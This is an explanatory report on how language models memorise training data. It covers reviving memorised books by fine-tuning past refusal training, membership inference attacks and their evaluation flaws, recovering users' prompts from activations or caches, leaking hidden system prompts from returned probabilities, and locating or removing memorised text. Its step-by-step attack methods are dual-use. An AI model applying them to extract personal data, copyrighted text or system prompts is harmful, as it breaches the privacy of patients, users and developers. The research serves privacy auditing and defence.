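The table also does not rank the models by risk. The researchers used different settings for each model and mostly reported the single run that recovered the most text. GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the end of the first chapter, so the experiment does not show whether it had memorised the second. These models date from 2025, and developers may have changed their training data or safeguards since then.

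### Books that reappear after fine-tuning

Developers train their models to refuse requests for long copyrighted passages. This makes extraction harder but does not necessarily remove anything from the weights. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 (training them further on a small set of new examples) to turn summaries of excerpts from novels into full prose. They then gave the models summaries from books that were not among those examples.

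Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words from any of the 81 test books. After fine-tuning on novels by Haruki Murakami, it reproduced up to 467 consecutive words from *The Hunger Games*. Since the book was not in the fine-tuning data, the model must have memorised the passage earlier.

Fine-tuning on public-domain novels by Virginia Woolf led the model to reproduce about as much of Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* as fine-tuning on Murakami did, while fine-tuning on machine-written stories led it to reproduce much less. The researchers suggest that real novels reactivate what the model learned from similar texts in its original training.

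They also compared three versions of Llama 3.1 405B, this time measuring coverage, the percentage of a book's words that appear in at least one output as part of a matching run of five or more words. Coverage reached 92% in the version that wasn't trained to follow instructions. It was between 10.5% and 24.5% in the instruction-trained version, and rose to between 49.7% and 80.3% after fine-tuning on Murakami.

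The paper's best-known claim, that fine-tuned models can reproduce 85% to 90% of some books, is also based on coverage. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (September 2026), Cooper called coverage an invalid way to measure memorisation. He is the lead author of the two studies on extraction probabilities and a co-author of the one by Ahmed and colleagues, so his criticism is not independent of the other evidence here.

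His main objection is that five words are far too few. A phrase such as "two cups on the table" can easily appear both in a novel and in new prose by a model that never saw the novel. The method makes such coincidences more likely, because each model writes 100 versions of every excerpt and the researchers compare them all with the entire book. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, coverage was between 20% and 51% even though no output matched more than 20 consecutive words of its excerpt.

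Cooper also argues that the prompts can leak the text. Each summary is about half as long as the excerpt and keeps its names, events and order. Liu and colleagues discard matches that repeat five consecutive words of the summary, but a model can still reassemble the summary's scattered words in the same order as the book. To measure this leakage, Cooper wants the procedure repeated on books published after the models were trained.

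The fine-tuning on machine-written stories shows why such a control matters. Liu and colleagues described its results as almost no extraction, but GPT-4o's coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* was still 19.4%. Cooper points out that it is inconsistent to treat such a figure as almost no extraction in a control but as extraction of a fifth of a book elsewhere.

A revised version of the paper adds two controls and a breakdown by length. Average coverage was 0.9% when Liu and colleagues compared pairs of unrelated books, and 11.1% when they compared a book with the fine-tuned models' output for an unrelated one. For models fine-tuned and tested on the same author, average coverage was 35.2%, so nearly a third of that could arise without memorisation. Neither control tests for leaks from the prompts, because the prompts did not summarise the book used for the comparison.

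The breakdown by length largely supports Cooper's objection. In the tests on authors other than the one used for fine-tuning, 76.6% of the covered words were in matches of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in matches of 50 words or more. Average coverage was 48.5%, so these long matches made up roughly 3% of a book. The share was far higher for some books. In GPT-4o's outputs, matches that long covered 68.9% of *Coraline* and 43.6% of both *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*.

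The long passages are genuine, as Cooper himself accepts. He considers it well established that fine-tuning can bring out text a model memorised earlier, and mentions previous work that recovered *New York Times* articles from ChatGPT this way. Leaks from the prompt can't explain hundreds of identical words, and about 40% of GPT-4o's matches longer than 20 words came from a different part of the book than the one its prompt summarised.

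The 85% to 90% figures do not measure the share of a book that a model has memorised. They also do not mean that a customer could get a readable copy, since the matches are scattered over thousands of outputs and the prompts have to be written from the book. Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o outputs alone cost about $11,500, or roughly $140 per book.

### What makes a model memorise a text

Repetition in the training data is probably the main reason some books are much easier to extract than others. As Liu and colleagues note, Carlini and colleagues showed in 2022 that memorisation increases with the number of copies of a text and with model size. This fits the experiments on invented biographies and random bits.

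Outsiders usually don't know how many copies of a published book were in the training data, so they use indirect measures. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between a book's number of ratings on Goodreads and its average coverage. They also searched two large collections of web text for the 50 longest passages they had extracted from each book, and found about three-quarters of them, ignoring differences in punctuation and capital letters. Popular books therefore reach models through quotations and copies on websites as well as collections of complete books.

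The three models had also memorised much the same books, with correlations of at least 0.90 between their coverage scores. This suggests that training data affects what a model memorises more than its design does. But these correlations rest on the disputed five-word measure, and some of the agreement may only show that certain books have more predictable prose.

The length of the prompt should also matter. Many passages can follow "The next morning", but usually only one follows a particular sequence of 50 tokens, so a longer prompt gives the attention heads more information to identify the passage. In the experiments on commercial models, each new request included the model's earlier output, so a model that began accurately received a longer passage from the book each time.

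Memorisation is therefore hard to summarise in one number. The 0.74% measured on Wikipedia applies to one model, one kind of text and prompts of 50 tokens. The rate could be much higher with a different model, more heavily copied texts or longer prompts.

### Personal data

Results for novels and encyclopedia entries do not show how often personal data can be extracted. A bestseller may appear in the training data hundreds of times and contain 100,000 words, while a patient's phone number may appear once and take up only a few tokens. Repetition and length make a book easier to extract and easier to recognise in the model's output.

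The 50-token rule is of little use for a phone number, but the comparison with unseen text still works. Suppose someone knows the area code and asks a model for the remaining seven digits. A random guess is right once in 10 million attempts. If the model gives the correct number 1% of the time, it is right 100,000 times as often as random guessing, which is strong evidence of memorisation even though the match is only seven digits long.

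An email address can be much easier to guess. If a company uses the format firstname.lastname, a model can produce the correct address of an employee whose details were not in its training data. An engineer would need to compare the results with those for real employees of similar companies who were absent from the training data. Without this comparison, a study that counts every correct address as a leak will overstate what the model has memorised, much as the 10-token test did on Wikipedia. The employee may suffer the same harm whether the model memorised the address or guessed it, but removing data from the weights would prevent only the leak of a memorised address.

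Near-copies also need different treatment depending on the type of text. A medical letter with five altered tokens may still reveal the diagnosis, while a phone number with one wrong digit is useless or belongs to someone else.

Fine-tuning may be a risk for personal data too. Liu and colleagues report that Borkar and colleagues (2025) and Goel and colleagues (2026) observed a similar reactivation of earlier training when they fine-tuned models on data containing personal information. It is therefore unsafe to assume that a fine-tuned model keeps personal details private because the original did. These findings do not show how many people are affected, but even a very low rate could matter. If a model trained on a million patient letters revealed one in 10,000 of them, it would expose 100 patients.

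### What silence at the output leaves open

If a model never produces a sensitive passage in a thousand prompts, this shows only that the passage is hard to extract with those prompts. If the passage has a one in 100,000 chance of appearing each time, a thousand prompts would find it only about 1% of the time. It could appear much more often with a longer prompt or after fine-tuning, as the long passages from GPT-4o did. A refusal is even less informative, since it can hide text that the model would otherwise produce.

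The evidence that models contain more than they output is strong, but none of it came from tracing memory cells or reading features. The comparison with unseen text requires the probability of each token, which anyone with the weights can calculate. The commercial services that Ahmed and colleagues tested did not provide these probabilities, so outsiders had to rely on what the models wrote. A developer could therefore run a much more sensitive test for memorised data than its customers can, without understanding how the model stores it. The test would not show which weights hold a memorised passage, which an engineer would need to know to remove it from them.

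## What internal access reveals about training data and user input

Geva and colleagues also predicted that memory cells might help with membership inference, in which an attacker already has a text, such as a letter from a clinic, and wants to know whether the model's developer trained on it. This is easier than extraction because the model does not have to produce any of the letter.

### Membership as a hypothesis test

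Membership inference means deciding whether a text is a member or a non-member of a model's training data. The attacker computes a score from the model and flags the text as a member if the score passes a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attack flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags.

The simplest attack uses the model's loss on the text, which is the average of −log₂ *p* over its tokens. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so the attacker flags any text with a low enough loss. Here are ten texts with invented losses, in bits per token:

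| Texts | Losses |
|---|---|
| Members | 2.1, 2.4, 2.6, 3.0, 3.5 |
| Non-members | 2.5, 2.9, 3.1, 3.3, 3.8 |

With a threshold of 2.7, the attack flags three of the five members and one of the five non-members, for a true-positive rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 20%. Lowering the threshold to 2.45 removes the false positive but misses one more member, so the rates fall to 40% and 0%. To compare attacks without choosing a threshold, researchers use the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the attack scores a random member as more likely to be in the training data than a random non-member. In the example, the member has the lower loss in 18 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.72, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

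Even an attack with a high detection rate and a low false-positive rate can be wrong about most of the texts it flags. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) tested an attack on 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack found 66.3% of the members, so it flagged 6,630 members and 100 non-members. If only one candidate in a thousand were a member, the same attack would flag 663 members and 9,990 non-members among a million candidates, and only about 6% of the flagged texts would be members.

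### Why large models give so little away

A text's loss usually depends far more on how predictable the text is than on whether the model has seen it. A standard legal notice has a low loss even in a model that never trained on that copy. At 0.002 bits per token, the average given earlier for a model with 8 billion weights, training on a 500-token letter would leave a trace of only about 1 bit. Two letters of that length can easily differ in predictability by hundreds of bits.

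Stronger attacks correct for this with reference models. In LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack, the attacker trains many models similar to the target, some with the text in their training data and some without. The score is

score = p(target's loss, if the text was in the training data) / p(target's loss, if it was not)

Suppose the clinic's letter has a loss of about 2.8 in the reference models trained on it and about 3.0 in the others. A loss of 2.8 in the target model then suggests that the letter was in its training data, regardless of how predictable the letter is.

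Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion weights to measure how well membership inference works. Each attack used 128 reference models. When the target model was trained once on each text, with about 20 training tokens per weight, the AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699. Larger models were not consistently more vulnerable. The AUC was highest for a model with 85 million weights and only 0.553 for the largest model.

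The attack worked better when the model had trained on the same data repeatedly. In a model with 140 million weights, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass through the data to 0.797 after ten. But developers commonly train large models for a single pass, and few outsiders could afford to train 128 versions of a commercial model. The single-pass results are therefore a rough upper limit on how well attacks that use less compute could work against such models, as long as the pattern holds above 1 billion weights.

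*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), a follow-up by other researchers, found that LiRA's precision, the share of flagged texts that are members of the training set, drops substantially when members are rare and the model generalises well. It recommends using the scores to rank texts by risk, not to identify particular texts as members.

Morris and colleagues found a similar limit for the simple loss attack. As the dataset grows relative to the model's capacity, the attack's score falls along an S-shaped curve from 1, which is perfect, to 0.5, which is guessing. They fitted the curve to small models and tested it on larger ones. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, the curve predicted scores of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55 on three datasets, and the actual scores were 0.96, 0.71 and 0.55. It was less accurate in the middle of the range for a model with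 124 million weights, where it predicted 0.75 and the actual score was 0.66.

By this law, the loss attack is no better than guessing once a model has trained on 100 or more tokens per weight. The model with 8 billion weights was trained on about 1,900 tokens per weight. But the law describes the average text in a collection without duplicates, so the attack could still detect a letter that was copied across many websites.

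An attacker can sometimes tell that a text was in a model's training data without being able to extract the text. Hayes and colleagues looked at the 1,000 texts that LiRA most strongly identified as members of the training data, from a collection in which half the texts were members. Of those 1,000, 713 were members. None was practical to extract, since even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. An engineer who tests only for extraction could therefore conclude that a model is safe when it still reveals whose records it was trained on.

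### Test sets that gave the answer away

Earlier studies reported AUCs of about 0.8 on large pretrained models, which seems inconsistent with these results. Hayes and colleagues explain that many of those studies used the date of a text as a stand-in for membership. In WikiMIA, a popular test set, Wikipedia articles written before 2017 count as members and articles written after 2023 count as non-members. An attack can do well on this test by distinguishing old subject matter from new, but it would then also flag a 2015 article as a member even if that article was never in the training data.

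In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) built a harder test from old and new versions of the same articles. Their attack's AUC on GPT-4 fell from 0.84 on a test set with the date flaw to 0.57 on the harder one, and on GPT-4o it fell from 0.83 to 0.55. Some of that drop may be because two versions of an article share wording, which makes them hard for any method to tell apart. But every method they tried also did poorly on the Pile, a public collection whose training and test texts come from a random split, scoring between 0.49 and 0.62.

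The attack itself needs only the model's text output:

1. Give the model the first half of the text and have it write 50 continuations.
2. For each one, measure how much of the real second half it covers with matching runs of words.
3. Take the highest result, and call the text a member if it passes a threshold.

The second step uses the kind of coverage measure that Cooper criticised as a way of estimating how much of a book a model has memorised. The measure is easier to defend here because coincidental matches also occur for non-members, so the threshold can allow for them.

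On the harder Wikipedia test, this attack did better than every "white-box" method on three LLaMA models and tied with the best one on a fourth. It did somewhat worse on the older test sets. It also trailed the loss attack on models fine-tuned on the texts in question, with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.85 compared with 0.77 to 0.92. The rival methods used only losses and token probabilities, which count as grey-box access in Casper and colleagues' terms. The study therefore shows that text output can be about as informative as probabilities, but it did not test attacks that read activations, gradients or neurons.

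### Attacks that read the internals

Researchers define "white-box" in different ways, which makes comparisons difficult. Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, include access to the full training set in their definition, but point out that someone with that access has no need to infer membership. The interesting case is an attacker or auditor who has the weights but not the training data. Gradients, for example, can help them infer whether a text was used in training, because a text the model has already been fitted to should require smaller changes to the weights than an unfamiliar one.

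*AttenMIA* (2026) introduces an attack that looks for differences in how attention heads process text that was in the training data and text that wasn't, and reports that it does significantly better than attacks based on output confidence. *LUMIA* (2024) uses linear probes on the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes for each token between layers. Both methods can use far more information than a single loss value.

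A probe trains on texts labelled as members or non-members of the training data, using hidden states that also contain information about each text's topic and period. If the two groups differ in date or style, the probe may learn that difference instead of membership, even more easily than a loss attack would. A fair comparison uses texts randomly split into the two groups before the model was trained.

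None of these studies shows that memory cells in particular help, so the 2020 prediction remains unconfirmed. There is also reason to doubt that they would help much, because each cell responds to many texts. A strong match shows only that the letter resembles something the model has learned, and a similar letter that was not in the training data could match just as strongly. To test the prediction, researchers would have to compare an attack that uses the match strengths with a loss attack on the same randomly divided texts.

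Membership inference works much better on fine-tuned models, because developers often train on a small dataset several times. The attack by Ilić and colleagues needs only token probabilities from the fine-tuned model and the original. Its score is the total increase in log-probability from fine-tuning divided by the total decrease, counting only tokens that the fine-tuned model fails to predict. Tokens that the model predicts correctly are weak evidence of membership, since they were usually easy for the original model too.

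On news articles, this attack found 82.6% of the members in a fully fine-tuned GPT-2 at a false-positive rate of 1%. It found only 1.5% when the model was fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. For Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, it found 99.0% with full fine-tuning and 17.6% with LoRA. A hospital that wants to fine-tune a model on patient letters could therefore greatly reduce this risk by using LoRA, without knowing which parts of the model store the letters.

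### Turning activations back into a prompt

Internal access can expose user input as well as training data. The activations depend on the user's prompt and identify it almost perfectly, even though many steps inside a transformer discard information. Attention, for example, blends several vectors into one, and different blends could in principle give the same result.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability one, any two different prompts give different vectors at the last token of the final layer. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. The theorem covers models that, like GPT-2, process text from left to right.

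The proof considers the squared distance between the final vectors **r** of two prompts, *s* and *s*′, as a function of the model's weights θ:

*h*(θ) = ‖**r**(*s*; θ) − **r**(*s*′; θ)‖²

The prompts collide if *h* is zero. Every operation in the model is analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so *h* is analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, much as a curve drawn on a sheet of paper has no area. Weights that separate the two prompts are easy to construct, so *h* is not zero everywhere. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of producing a collision. Nikolaou and colleagues also show that a gradient step cannot map a region with volume to a set with no volume, so training does not create collisions either. Since the vocabulary and prompt length are limited, there are finitely many pairs of prompts, and the result holds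 for all of them at once.

The theorem assumes that the starting weights come from a continuous distribution and that training consists of a finite number of gradient steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. The function *f* in the feed-forward layers must also be analytic. This rules out the original version, which turns negative numbers into zero, but the smoother functions in current models qualify. Someone could still create a collision deliberately by giving two tokens the same embedding. The proof also assumes exact real numbers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that actual models store numbers with finite precision, so two vectors that differ in theory could be identical after rounding.

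For this reason the tests matter as much as the theorem. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, in several models and found no collisions. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, added every possible next token to each, and compared over 343 billion pairs per model, again finding none. Rounding the weights to 4 bits produced no collisions either.

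Although only one prompt fits, finding it by trying every possibility could mean checking about 10⁹⁴ prompts, for a prompt of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000. The SIPIT algorithm avoids this search if the attacker has the vector for every token at some layer. The first vector depends only on the first token, so the attacker runs candidate tokens through the model until one produces a match. Once the first token is known, the second vector depends only on the second token, so the attacker can repeat the process for each token in turn. This takes at most 20 × 50,000, or one million, checks, and SIPIT uses gradients to try the most likely candidates first.

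The method recovered all 100 test prompts from GPT-2 Small exactly, taking an average of 28 seconds each. The prompts were 20 tokens long, and one in ten was a random string of tokens, so the method does not depend on guessing plausible English. It also recovered every 10-token prompt from 4-bit versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The attacker must be able to run the model but doesn't need to know what any neuron or attention head does.

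Recovering the prompt from the last vector alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave finding an efficient method to future work. A later study, *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), uses a vector for every token and still identifies efficient computation as the main difficulty.

### Caches, embeddings and probabilities

Services often keep other numbers derived from a prompt, such as the attention cache, which stores the attention keys and values of earlier tokens so that the software doesn't have to recompute them for each new one. Nikolaou and colleagues mention a leaked cache as a natural target, although their experiments used hidden states. The same token-by-token comparison should work on the cache. It may be simpler in the first layer, where the keys and values depend only on a token and its position, so an attacker with the weights could prepare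 a table in advance.

Text is harder to recover from text embeddings, which are single vectors that each represent a whole passage. Search systems store them to find passages with similar meanings. With only one vector per passage, an attacker cannot work through the tokens one at a time. Earlier researchers instead trained a second model to reconstruct text from such outputs, and the results were usually approximate. However, an embedding is large enough that it could encode a passage's exact wording. A vector of 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each has 16,384 bits, while 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 need only about 1,700.

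Even the probabilities that some services return can stand in for an activation. The model computes them from its final vector **h** and the unembedding vectors **w**, so for any two tokens *i* and *j*

log(*p*ᵢ / *p*ⱼ) = (**w**ᵢ − **w**ⱼ) · **h**

If **h** has 1,024 dimensions, the probabilities of 1,025 suitable tokens give enough equations to solve for it. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) shows that someone without the unembedding matrix can still recover **h** up to an unknown linear transformation. Its method trains a second model to reconstruct the prompt from this information. A provider that returns the full list of probabilities may therefore leak a hidden system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model), even if it keeps the model's weights secret.

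A service that stores or transmits hidden states or caches should protect them as carefully as the text they came from. Deleting a conversation but keeping its cache may leave the whole conversation recoverable, and sending hidden states to another company's server lets that company read the prompt if it also has the model. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that the same data-protection duties should apply to hidden states as to prompts. The risk is greatest with open-weight models, because anyone who steals the states can download the weights needed to decode them.

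This also affects people who monitor models by reading their internals. A company that saves activations to run new probes on them later is in effect keeping a record of what its users typed. If it runs the probes immediately and saves only their scores, it keeps far less information about what users typed.

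## Locating stored data and removing it

Suppose a clinic discovers that its model has memorised a patient's letter. It could retrain the model without the letter, but this is very expensive for a large model. Research on where transformers store data has raised hopes of a cheaper method, in which the clinic would find the weights that hold the letter and change only those.

Each step can fail. The letter may not sit in a small set of weights, and changing the weights may only stop some prompts from producing it. The model may also need the same weights for other things. Researchers call the removal of chosen data from a trained model unlearning, and a successful method has to pass three tests:

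1. The model no longer outputs the data, whatever the prompt.
2. Nobody can recover the data by training the model further or by working with its internals.
3. The model keeps its other abilities.

The ideal result is a model that behaves as if it had never seen the letter. Making the letter as improbable as possible is a different goal, and it is risky because if the model produces nonsense whenever someone types the letter's opening words, that person may infer that the letter was in the training data.

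### Tracing one fact

The best-known attempt to find and change stored information deals with facts, not passages of text. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked where a model finds the answer when it completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the software saves every vector it computes.
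2. In the corrupted run, the software adds random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle". The model can no longer tell what the sentence is about, so "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the software replaces the vector at one token and one layer with the vector from the clean run.

The effect of the restored vector is

effect = P(Seattle, with noise and one vector restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

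The researchers repeat the third run for every token and layer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example in which noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. If restoring one vector raised the probability back to 70%, most of the information the model needed to answer would have passed through that vector.

Meng and colleagues averaged the effects over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector recovered up to 8.7 of those points, with the largest effect in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name. Restoring only the output of the feed-forward layers at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

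Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle feed-forward layers recall facts about the Space Needle as soon as the model has read its name. Attention then copies the result to the position where the model predicts the next word. This fits Geva and colleagues' account of feed-forward layers as memories and adds causal evidence that they did not have.

### Rewriting the fact

To test their conclusion, Meng and colleagues tried to change what a single feed-forward layer recalls. Their editing method is called ROME, for Rank-One Model Editing. It treats the layer's matrix of values, *W*, as a memory in which a key is the whole pattern of match strengths across the cells, and not the key of any one cell. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the method works as follows:

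1. Run the model on 50 short random texts that end in "The Space Needle". Average the match strengths at the last token to get a key **k** for the subject.
2. Search for an output vector **v** that makes the model complete the prompt with "Paris". The search also penalises changes to how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that it still describes the same kind of object.
3. Change the matrix so that it turns **k** into **v**:

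*W*′ = *W* + **Λ**(*C*⁻¹**k**)ᵀ, where **Λ** = (**v** − *W***k**) / ((*C*⁻¹**k**)ᵀ**k**)

The matrix *C* records which match strengths tend to occur together in ordinary text. Including it minimizes the disturbance to the layer's other memories.

A simplified case shows why it is hard to edit one fact without disturbing others. If **k** has length 1 and *C* has no effect, the edit changes the output for any other key **q** by (**q** · **k**)(**v** − *W***k**). The output for a key at right angles to **k** does not change. But if another Seattle landmark's key has a dot product of 0.5 with **k**, its output moves half as far towards Paris as the Space Needle's.

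Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false facts in GPT-2 XL. After an edit, the model nearly always gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one, and it did so for 96.4% of reworded prompts. For similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, it gave the true answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before the edits. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did about as well on the edited facts but lowered the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%. Studying the model's internals therefore led to a more precise edit than fine-tuning did.

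However, the edit works in only one direction. The model stores "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" separately from "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", so changing both takes two edits. This matters for personal data because an engineer who edits the answer to "Mr Smith's diagnosis is" may leave the model able to name Mr Smith when someone asks who has the disease.

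### Why the traced layer is not the best one to edit

Hase and colleagues tested whether edits work best in the layers where causal tracing finds the strongest effect, as they should if tracing finds where a fact is stored. They used ROME to edit 652 facts in different layers of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and measured how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability each edit achieved. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results for each fact raised this only to 94.8%. In layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits in this model, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit.

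One reason tracing predicted edit success so poorly is that the edits almost always worked. ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation to predict. But tracing was also a poor predictor for other editing methods and other measures of success, such as whether an edit carried over to reworded prompts. This was true even when the aim was to erase a fact, the kind of edit closest to data protection. Across five kinds of edit and four methods, tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

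Both findings can be true because causal tracing shows where information about a fact passes through the model as it reads a prompt, while an editing experiment shows where a change to the weights can alter the answer. Since every layer adds to the same residual stream, a change in one layer can override what the others contribute. Suppose layers 16 to 20 together add 4 points to the score for "Seattle". If an edit to layer 6 adds 6 points to the score for "Paris", the model answers "Paris", even though the later layers still add 4 points to the score for "Seattle".

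Hase and colleagues suggest this explanation but do not test it. They note that it is odd for the location of an edit to matter so little, since later layers depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones. They accept that tracing was useful for showing that the feed-forward layers and the last token of the subject's name play a special role, but it does not show which layer to edit for a particular fact.

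Overriding a model's old answer is enough to correct an error, but not to delete someone's diagnosis, because the original information may still be in the weights. A successful edit therefore does not prove that the engineer has found where the data was stored, or that the data is gone.

### Finding the neurons for one passage

*Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023) presents two benchmarks for methods that locate text a model has memorised word for word. In the INJ benchmark, the researchers write new information into a small set of weights and check whether a method can find those weights. The DEL benchmark uses passages that the model memorised in ordinary training. The researchers switch off the neurons that a method identifies and measure how much of the passage the model forgets.

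In INJ, the location of the stored passage is known but artificial, since ordinary training may spread a passage much more widely. DEL uses passages the model really memorized, but nobody knows where it stores them. Methods adapted from network pruning, which finds parts that a network can do without, did well. However, *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) notes that removing the neurons often affected the model's memory of other passages too.

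Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) ran an experiment in *Memorization Sinks* that helps explain this. They trained small models on 20,000 simple stories that appeared once and 100 that appeared 128 times. In a second version of the data, they attached a string of random tokens to each repeated story. They then tried to find and switch off the neurons responsible for the memorised text. One method, which estimates each neuron's importance from gradients, worked very well on the random strings but poorly on the ordinary stories. Removing the stories also damaged the model's general ability more than removing the strings did.

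The likely reason is that a random string has nothing in common with other texts, so the model can store it separately. A story shares words, grammar and plots with many other texts. Ghosal and colleagues prove, for a simplified network, that training does not lead to a solution that keeps a memorized story separate from what the model uses to process other texts. A patient's letter resembles a story far more than a random string, so experiments with random data probably make such letters look easier to remove than they are.

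### How memorised text takes hold during training

In September 2026, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues reported a more hopeful result for Pythia, a family of open models, in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given 32 tokens, continued with exactly the next 32. They split the memorised passages into those with more than five copies in the training data and those with five or fewer, and compared both groups with passages the models had not memorised.

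They estimated how much each part of a training step changes the model's loss on a given passage:

change in loss = −(sensitivity × size of update × cos θ)

Sensitivity measures how strongly the passage's loss reacts to changes in the weights, and θ is the angle between the update and the direction that would lower that loss most. A cosine of 1 means the update lowers the loss as much as an update of its size can, and a negative cosine means it makes the model forget the passage.

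In the model with 1 billion weights, memorised passages benefited more from their own appearances in training than passages the model did not memorise. The cosine measuring this benefit was 0.3 to 0.4 for frequent memorised passages, about 0.25 for rare ones and 0.18 for passages that were not memorised. For the frequent passages, updates from other texts had a negative cosine, so the model kept forgetting the passages and needed more copies to relearn them. The rare passages were mostly free of this interference, which helps to explain how a model can memorise a text from very few copies.

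By step 10,000, about 7% of the way through training, the model already predicted over 80% of the tokens in the memorised passages correctly. At that step, a simple classifier that used only the loss could already predict with 84.4% accuracy which passages the model would end up memorising. Adding measurements from inside the model raised this to 90.6%. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, accuracy rose from 77.3% to 88.3%.

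Here the internal measurements clearly improve on a simpler method, but only in a test with 128 passages, half of them memorised. In a real collection, memorised passages would be far rarer and false alarms more common. Computing these measurements for the whole training set would also be infeasible.

Eichin and colleagues then set the weights with the most influence on the memorised passages to zero. In the 1-billion-weight model, zeroing 0.002% of the weights was enough to stop it from reciting the passages, and the loss on other text rose by less than 0.1. Many of these weights were in the attention layers. In models up to that size, switching off a single attention head could have the same effect. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024) had already linked recitation to an attention head in GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model.

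These results are consistent with the difficulty of locating a single passage, because the head seems to serve many passages at once. Switching it off removes the model's ability to recite in general, not just its ability to recite one passage, and may leave the text stored in the model. In the experiment with random bits described earlier, old feed-forward weights still helped a model predict sequences that it could no longer recall with its new attention weights. Someone who trained a new head or repaired the old one might therefore recover the passages. Eichin and colleagues say it is still unclear how robust their intervention is.

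### Removing what few texts have in common

An engineer could remove the parts of the weights that a model uses for only a few texts, rather than look for particular passages. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, find these parts by measuring curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction.

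For a single memorised text, the curvature is high in some directions, because a small change along them can make the model lose the exact wording. These directions differ from one text to the next, so they are flat when the curvature is averaged over many texts. For example, a direction used by all of 1,000 texts, with a curvature of 1 for each, has an average of 1. A direction used by only one of them may have a curvature of 100 for that text and zero for the rest, which gives an average of 0.1.

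To find the flat directions in a feed-forward matrix *W*, the researchers proceed as follows:

1. Run about 20 million tokens through the model. Save the activations **a** that enter the matrix and the gradients **g** at its output.
2. Average the products **aa**ᵀ and **gg**ᵀ over all tokens to get two matrices, *A* and *G*.
3. Find the main directions **v** of *A* and **u** of *G*, known as eigenvectors. Each has a number that measures its strength, μ for **v** and λ for **u**. Each pair of directions gives one component of *W*, with an estimated curvature of λμ.
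4. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they make up 60% of the total, and delete the others.

The method doesn't require a list of texts to forget, though the researchers used memorised passages to decide which layers to edit. They applied it to three layers of OLMo 2 7B and compared it with two alternatives. BalancedSubnet, from Sakarvadia and colleagues' *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* (2025), uses a list of memorised texts to learn which weights to switch off. The other alternative uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to delete the weakest components of a matrix, and requires no text.

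| Method | Memorised training passages still recited | Memorised historical quotations still recited | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| Curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |

The curvature method stopped most recitation, including recitation of quotations that nobody had listed for removal. BalancedSubnet failed on most of the unlisted quotations. But deleting the weakest components with SVD, which uses no information about curvature, did almost as well in this model. The curvature method's advantage was clearer in a model with 1 billion weights, which still recited 27.7% of the quotations after the curvature edit and 39.6% after SVD.

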